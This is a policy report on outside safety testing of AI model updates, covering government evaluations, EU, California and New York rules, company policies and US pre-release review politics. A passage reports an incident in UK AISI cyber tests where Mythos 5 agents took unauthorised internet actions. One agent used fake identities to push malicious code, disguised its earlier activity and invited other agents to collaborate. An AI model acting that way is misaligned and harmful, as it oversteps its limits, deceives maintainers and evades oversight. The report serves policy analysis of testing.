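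The institutes also did not test computer use, the most conspicuous new feature. Their agents worked through text commands, code and files, and none of the tools they list let the model control a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic assessed computer use itself and concluded that its existing tests captured the risks well enough. It judged, for example, that attackers who needed a model to click through programs for them would lack the knowledge to pose an extreme threat. Anthropic also reported that unnamed outsiders had independently red-teamed the feature. Anthropic's reasoning may well have been sound, but the joint government test did not check it.

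It's also unclear how closely the tested build matched the released one. US AISI and UK AISI state that they tested a pre-deployment version and that an updated version might give different results. They identify the tested version by the released model's name and date and list no differences, which suggests the two were close but doesn't confirm it.

US AISI's grader shows that Anthropic had supplied at least one version with reduced safeguards. The institutes don't mention using it to measure dangerous abilities. If they didn't, it probably mattered little for routine laboratory questions or hacking puzzles, which a model has less reason to refuse. It would have mattered more if US AISI had asked about weapons.

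US AISI and UK AISI had access for a "limited period" whose length they did not disclose. They expected users to find better ways to draw out the model's abilities and bypass its safeguards. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a patient or well-funded user might have got better results from the model. The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to take them as a sign that the model was safe to release. They planned more extensive tests after deployment.

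Anthropic received the initial findings before the launch, when it could still have acted on them. Neither the company nor the institutes describe any resulting change in their published accounts of the test. Anthropic's launch announcement mentioned the joint testing, but the results only became public four weeks later. Customers were already using the model by then, including businesses that might have wanted to know how easily its safeguards could be bypassed.

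### The joint test of o1

The institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1, the full version of a model that had been out as o1-preview since September 2024. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the joint report followed on 18 December. Unlike the Sonnet report, this one had no section on safeguards, and UK AISI again withheld its biology results. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped US AISI with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

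The clearest change was in hacking. Within ten attempts, o1 solved 45% of the Cybench challenges, while o1-preview solved 35%. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did, one of which it solved in all ten attempts. On UK AISI's apprentice tasks, o1 solved 36%, compared with 46% for the upgraded Sonnet. NIST judged o1 largely on par with the comparison models in other areas.

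US AISI and UK AISI disclosed more about the build of o1 they tested than they had about the build of Sonnet. The o1 build lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to add ways for it to recover from errors. On a set of UK AISI tasks involving tools that might be faulty, it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for the preview it was meant to replace. The institutes made no claims about other versions of o1 and thought that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests. OpenAI's customers may therefore have received a more capable model than the one the two governments tested.

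## Which updates the laws, codes and company policies send to outside evaluators

The US and British institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Anthropic chose to let them. Some written rules now leave developers slightly less choice. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers contains a general duty to have outside evaluators test a model, but it relies on the developer to judge whether an update has changed enough for the duty to apply. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and the leading companies' own policies contain no such general duty. Executive Order 14409 created a separate American review for models that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability.

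### When the EU code requires a new assessment

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", and to reduce the dangers. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety chapter.

An update does not usually count as a new model under the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anything a company does to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's "lifecycle". If GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 came from the same initial run, for instance, they would count as one model. The company has to keep assessing that model throughout its life, so an update's importance depends on how much it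 changes the risk.

Before a company first offers a model in the EU, it carries out a full assessment and explains in a Model Report why the risks are acceptable. It sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. One example in the code is a material change in the model's abilities or behaviour through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", meaning the computing power a model uses to answer. This covers most kinds of update, including ones that don't change the weights.

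When the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the change. A full assessment includes outside evaluation unless an exception applies. But the company doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate", and it could argue that an outside test of a previous version qualifies. Reusing a biology test, for example, would be reasonable if the update only made the model faster. The code doesn't limit how old a reused test can be.

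A company must also give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, based on a new full assessment. This should catch a series of updates that were each too small to require an updated report. The company can skip the six-monthly report if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a model already assessed. A developer that releases a stronger version every few weeks could use the second exemption repeatedly, but it would still have to assess each stronger version if the change was material.

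### The duty to use outsiders, and how an update can avoid it

In a full assessment, companies must test the model themselves and also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The duty applies separately to each risk, so an update might need an outside cyber test but no outside biology test. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

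A company may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and couldn't find qualified ones. The code suggests a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days. Some point releases are about that far apart, so a company that updates monthly would need to have evaluators lined up already. A company that finds no qualified evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

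The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models matters more for updates. The company compares the update with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time, and has to meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the update could cause the harm.
- The update scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
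- It knows of no difference between the two models that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect an increase.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises this exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe", which makes it sound stricter than it is. The company runs the benchmarks itself, and a lack of known differences does not prove comparable safety. The code does tell companies to leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information.

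An update can also avoid outside testing because it resembles a reference model that had none. A model can serve as the reference if it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, or if it was on the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025. In both cases, the company must also know the model well and have no other reason to think it unsafe. An older model can therefore qualify even if no outsider ever tested it, and so can a newer one if the company failed to find outside evaluators for it.

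If a company compared each update with the last exempt one, its models could drift far from any it had fully assessed. The code's wording suggests this isn't allowed. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and elsewhere the code treats exempt models as not having completed parts of that assessment. The code doesn't explicitly rule out such comparisons, though, and a company might read it differently.

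Companies have to justify any use of these exceptions to the AI Office, but not necessarily in time for the Office to object. The first Model Report is due by the day of release. An updated report is due within five business days of its final approval inside the company, and the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim version. The public may be told nothing, because signatories publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they don't have to publish one for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

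### What the EU code promises an evaluator

Outside evaluators should get enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. This is not a required minimum, so a shorter window, like the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is not automatically a breach.

The code also promises "adequate" access to the model, including its internals and a version with the fewest safeguards "as appropriate". The glossary allows three standards of what is appropriate:

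- "best practice", which developers of these models generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk at the time
- "the state of the art", which goes beyond best practice
- "more innovative" methods, which go beyond the state of the art.

The first standard is somewhat circular, since the companies that must provide access also determine what counts as accepted practice. Charnock and colleagues object that the code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. They match its three standards to their own levels of access, with the lightest level for minor updates.

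Signatories also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, or to delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. Outsiders could therefore test an update that nobody tested before release, but the exception for "similarly safe or safer" models applies here too.

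### Who has signed, and whether anyone is enforcing it

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the relevant one here. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the AI Act if they offer models in the EU, but they can show compliance by other means.

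Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can now demand information or access to a model, order a company to reduce risks, have a model restricted or withdrawn, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office prefers to start with private technical discussions with companies and use these powers only if needed.

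The Office has started to use them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An October issue, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), had noted criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

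More staff would not solve the whole problem. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office is enforcing the rules using definitions that still come partly from the companies, including their view of when they have tested enough. It proposes a public classification of the companies' choices, so that outsiders could see them without the Office dictating them. For updates, it would be most useful to know what each company treats as a "material" change. OpenAI made a start in July by outlining how its safety work fits the code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

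### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, also covers updates, but it requires disclosure rather than outside testing. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report can come out at the same time as the model (Mayer Brown, 2025). A system card can serve as the report, so a company that already publishes one for each point release may have little extra to do.

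Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A company that used none can comply by saying so. These developers must also publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

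The statute doesn't define "substantially modified" and leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a vague framework is presumably harder to violate. It is also legally unclear what would count as a violation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

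California lawmakers considered going further. A State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes amendments meant to carry out an expert working group's recommendation on third-party assessments, but the final law kept only the disclosure requirement. One advantage over the European approach is that California's reports are public, whereas most of the detail in an EU Model Report goes only to the AI Office.

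New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, the act relies on published safety policies and incident reports and has no general requirement for outside tests before release. It also appears to treat modified models as California's law does. The act was due to take effect in January 2027.

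### The companies' own triggers

Company policies mostly tie reassessment to how much a model has improved. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for most of 2025, a model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods, or six months' worth of further training and similar improvements. Anthropic committed to consulting outside experts on its assessments, but not to having outsiders test each update. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, put more weight on regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

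OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers an updated model if it could plausibly reach a danger threshold that the company's existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI then brings in outside testers if it judges that the release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 provides for a further risk assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The framework lets the company decide whether to use outside testers.

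These triggers can change at any time. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. They concluded that the policies were better suited to helping companies improve their own practices than to helping outsiders hold them accountable.

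Companies that score low for written commitments may still have good practices, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the outside tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet went beyond what Anthropic's policy required. But a company that sends evaluators more updates than it promised can stop without breaking its policy.

### Whether these triggers act too late

A trigger based on improvement works only if someone notices the improvement. Stelling and colleagues argue that reacting to problems as they appear may be inadequate for AI, because abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably and some possible harms are irreversible. A model might also hide its abilities during a test. They add that competition gives companies a reason to put speed ahead of safety, which matters here because the company that wants to launch also decides whether to reassess.

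Under the EU code, a company can use quick benchmarks to decide whether an update needs outside testing. If those benchmarks miss a dangerous new ability, the company may exempt the update from the test most likely to find it. Anthropic's old measures partly avoided this problem because the company could calculate compute and count months without noticing any new ability. But they were crude, and a short round of training on hacking tasks might not have triggered either one.

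The code already addresses part of this objection. Signatories must run lighter tests at points they set in advance, which can be based on elapsed time, computing power, new tools or wider access. They must also add a safety margin in case their tests understate what a model can do, and estimate when they will reach the next level of risk. These precautions are sensible and make the code less reactive than the company policies. But the lighter tests don't have to involve outsiders, so a company that misjudges what to look for could make the same mistake in every round of tests.

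Industry has argued for relying more on these judgements. It objects that reports on a fixed schedule take engineers away from safety research to write redundant documents, and says companies should report only when a model's risk profile shifts substantially. This is a fair objection to paperwork for a model that has barely changed, but a weaker one to a short outside test, because the test would help establish whether the risk profile had shifted.

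### One update under every rule

Suppose a developer released Model 8 in January, after outside evaluators had tested it for all four of the EU code's main risks. In April the developer plans to release Model 8.1. Further training has raised the model's score on a programming benchmark from 70% to 74%, and the new model can use a web browser and a command line, which Model 8 could not. Its biology scores haven't changed. The developer has signed the EU code and earns more than $500 million a year.

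Under the EU code, the developer first decides whether the change is material. The code lists new tools as an example of a material change, so the developer would need a good reason to decide otherwise. If it decides the change is material, it must complete a full assessment before the launch. The four-point gain might count as minor, but a model with a command line can carry out an attack that Model 8 could only describe. The developer would therefore struggle to claim the "similarly safe" exception for cyber, and probably for loss of control as well. It could claim the exception more easily for biology, unless the browser helped the model find information it had lacked.

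| Rule | Does Model 8.1 need a new assessment or report? | Must outsiders test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Probably a full assessment, if the developer accepts that the change is material | If so, yes for cyber and probably for loss of control; probably not for biology |
| California's SB 53 | A public report, if the developer considers the model "substantially modified" | No, but it must disclose any outside involvement |
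| New York's RAISE Act, once in force | Probably the same as in California | No |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Probably not, after three months and a modest gain | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 policy | Only if the model could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | Only if OpenAI judges that it needs deeper testing and testers are available |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 policy | Probably, if the new tools count as a meaningful new capability | No |

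The developer could also decide that the tools make no material difference and launch Model 8.1 in April without any outside test. If it could defend that judgement, it would have broken none of these rules. The AI Office might not receive an updated report until the six-monthly one fell due in July, about three months after customers started using the model.

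## The US pre-release review of 2026 and the order in which governments get access

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary government review for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. By the end of September, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit a launch to approved customers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American testers had examined them. The order lets the government help choose a model's first users if the developer agrees, but it contains no rule on when allied governments get access.

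### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave several departments 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model has passed it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists think tank's proposal for improving the order, interprets the wording to mean both. NIST,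 which houses CAISI, helps design the process, but the order doesn't list it among the agencies to consult on this decision.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
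- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order adds that nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may be weeks before its public release. News reports, including AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), have instead described the 30 days as coming before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give Model 9.1 to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government's access could start on 1 September and would end on 1 October. If the developer then changed the model in response to the partners' complaints, the order doesn't provide for a second review before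 the public launch. It also doesn't specify when the government's access ends if there is no partner stage, which may be common for routine updates.

Thirty days is also a maximum. A developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms.

The order doesn't mention updates, but it refers to "AI models" and "model(s) under development", and an update could easily be one. If an update took a model past the threshold for the first time, the NSA director could presumably declare it covered. It's less clear whether a new version of a model that is already covered would inherit that status or have to be benchmarked again. The order also leaves open whether a new tool or a loosened filter would count. Because the threshold concerns only cyber ability, an update that made a model much better at biology would not trigger the review.

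The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers. The order provides no new money, so agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets.

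### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order makes the benchmark secret but not the framework, so policymakers and other observers had expected to see the details. A White House official said the administration wasn't going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

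Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed by officials or companies, as reported in Axios' *Scoop*. By their account, it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only those with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the government has to store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

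The exclusion of open models is a significant gap. A developer can withdraw or patch a closed model after a bad result, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Pre-release testing therefore arguably matters more for open models. However, few open models may be capable enough to reach the threshold, and the administration may not want to burden American companies that compete with Chinese open models.

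Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This is probably the framework's most useful feature for judging an update, but testing a near-final build leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find.

The definition is vague, so it is unclear which point releases it covers. An update to a company's strongest model would probably count as state of the art, but an update to a cheaper model might not, even if it made that model as capable as the stronger one was when the government reviewed it a few months earlier.

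### The June restrictions

The government intervened in two launches before the framework existed. In June, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a Commerce Department directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably check every user's nationality.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. AsiaOne quoted Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, as saying that almost nobody in his industry believed the restrictions had "any factual basis". The restrictions turned out to be temporary.

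The other launch was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would go to customers approved by the administration, about 20 at first. OpenAI didn't think the model had crossed the company's risk threshold, but acknowledged that it could pose unforeseen dangers, especially when combined with other tools.

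The government stepped in on GPT-5.6 even though it was a point release. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Capability is a sensible basis for deciding which updates need attention, but officials have to know what an update can do. They knew in this case because OpenAI had already let the White House preview the model. A developer that considered an update minor might not have offered a preview.

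The request also made the system seem less voluntary. According to Axios' source, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got access, without any law, process or oversight.

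In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. ChinaTechNews carried the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases.

The official may be right in a narrow legal sense. But the Commerce directive had just shown that the government could make a company withdraw a model, and any developer that received a request would have known this. This doesn't mean OpenAI acted out of fear, since Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic shut down its models. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress may want to consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies'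 cooperation with the order.

### How UK AISI lost early access

The US government's role grew again in September, when the order in which governments test a model became an issue. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access before the launch, but not UK AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

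Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available, but its safeguards let vetted researchers do cybersecurity and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks. UK AISI could presumably study Fable 5.1 after its launch, but those blocks would have hidden much of what the institute usually measures.

In its announcement, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government to expand access to international partners. This restriction doesn't fully explain the decision because, as Ticong points out, UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though the government had also restricted that model to selected American organisations.

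On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A broader explanation emerged two days later, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly understood the request to cover all three models. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, and OpenAI declined to comment.

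The stated aim, which Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported, was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior administration official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's earlier access to Anthropic's models. Perhaps American testers had always gone first but had previously finished early enough for the British to do some testing before the launch.

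The US government has a reasonable case for getting access first. A model that can find unknown flaws in software will find them in American systems too, and the government would like to fix them before anyone else learns of them. It's less clear that a friendly government's testers pose much of a threat. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October that the companies' own security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, withholding a model from the British for a few weeks would remove only a small part of the danger.

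The order neither requires nor rules out this arrangement. It lets the US government get access to a covered model before "other trusted partners" do, but the sources who described the framework to Axios didn't know whether any foreign government could be one of them.

Customers and UK AISI could already use the September models when Politico published its report. The institute had lost the chance to test them before launch, when a developer can still change a model fairly easily.

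Testing in sequence is especially awkward for frequent updates. A full 30-day American review, followed by the 20 business days that the EU code suggests for most evaluations, would take about eight weeks. A developer that released updates monthly would have to either wait much longer between releases or launch each update before the second government had finished. Commercial pressure makes early launches more likely than longer waits.

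### The incident in UK AISI's cyber tests

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 weeks after UK AISI disclosed a serious incident involving the model's predecessor. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in July that compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent must solve a hacking challenge. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. It gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most they could do.

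On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. When they reviewed the tests, they found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent had also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found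 and used its accounts and files.

Based on the figures, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These rates are not reliable estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some later agents built on an earlier agent's work. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But this explains only part of the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed. The institute could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

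UK AISI accepted some of the blame. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had also relied on general security monitoring and had not monitored the agents as they worked. It promised tighter network controls and real-time monitoring, and planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

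Anthropic acknowledged in August that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring, as Ticong reported. It's unclear which testers the pause affected.

The official explanations don't support the conclusion that UK AISI lost its early access because of the incident. The US official talked about securing American systems, and Anthropic about coordinating with the US government. The incident may still have weakened the institute's case for getting unreleased models with their safeguards off. It also shows why the August framework's secure storage and access logs are reasonable precautions, though logs alone would not have stopped an agent with an open internet connection.

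In an Anthropic simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though Anthropic warned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. Outside testers should check claims like this about an update, and UK AISI was unusually well placed to do so because it had seen Mythos 5 misbehave. Without early access to Mythos 5.1, it couldn't compare the two models before the launch.

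### The reversal in October

The US-first request lasted less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access without angering the White House. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, described the reversal as a sign that the administration was becoming more open to international work on AI safety. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the change covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister.

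Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access and said he was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

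His caution seems justified. The reversal removed an American objection but didn't give Britain any right to a model, and the governments published no terms that would stop the White House from making the same request again. UK AISI has continued to publish results, including *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December. Its summary doesn't state whether the tests took place before release, so it doesn't prove that early access has returned to normal.

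### The American centre's independence

Testers' freedom to report what they find matters more when only one government tests an update before release. CAISI's independence has become harder to judge during 2026. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

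The White House has also taken a more direct role. In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

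This reason is plausible because several agencies share responsibility for the review, and a test is of little use if its results don't reach the people who can act on them. Some observers also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Cairncross's office also asked for models to go to American testers before British ones. The people measuring a model's danger would therefore report to officials who had already taken positions on who should get new models. Those officials might welcome alarming results when they want to restrict a launch, or reassuring ones when they want to avoid a dispute with a company. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because the benchmark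 is secret and the centre no longer publishes.

The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It issued a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and had commissioned his science and technology advisers to write a report on risks.

A second government's tests offer a partial check on the first's, as in the parallel tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the US-first request, a British test might have followed later, but the developer would have had only the American results when deciding on its launch.

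The Federation of American Scientists argues that the NSA director should not both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, because nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch mistakes. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These organisations, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term contracts. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

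These centres have secure facilities and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity. They would have little stake in whether a particular model passes the threshold, because they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on government money, including from the department whose judgement they would be checking. Unless they could also publish some of their findings, they would be better at catching honest technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

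According to the proposal, another assessor would take more time and resources, but this would be manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. That argument is more convincing for a major new model than for a monthly update. Unless the government extended the 30-day window, the assessors would have to work within it, alongside the NSA and the other agencies.

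## Which point releases were tested, from 2024 to 2026

Outside testing of updates has been fairly common but uneven. Of 20 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from October 2024 to December 2026, at least 12 went to a named outside tester before launch, and the true number is probably higher. The dispute over who tests first involved a few models in the autumn of 2026.

### How the table counts a test

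A release counts as "tested" if public evidence shows that a named outside organisation examined it before launch. One test in one risk area is enough, so the label doesn't mean anyone checked the whole model. "Stated as not tested" would mean that the developer or a tester had said no outsider examined the release. "No public statement found" means that neither a named tester nor a denial was found.

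Unless a developer has denied using an outside tester, the lack of a public statement doesn't show that none was used. The developer may have used a tester under a confidential agreement, or credited one in a single paragraph of a very long system card. The tester may also publish later, as Apollo did with GPT-4o. The label "No public statement found" is therefore provisional and could change because of one sentence in a developer's document.

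None of the 20 releases is marked "stated as not tested". Claude Fable 5.1 comes closest, because Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model, from UK AISI before launch. But Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to unnamed American organisations, so someone outside the company may well have tested the shared weights.

The list is a selection, weighted towards main releases. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 are closer to new generations than point releases, but are useful for comparison with the smaller updates around them. "Behaviour" in the table covers deception, sabotage and acting outside instructions.

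| Release | Date | Outside testers named | Risk areas | Access window | Results public by release day | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Oct 2024 | US AISI, UK AISI, METR | Biology, cyber, autonomy, safeguards | "Limited period" | No, joint report four weeks later | Tested |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | CAISI, UK AISI | Safeguards | Not stated | Unclear | Tested |
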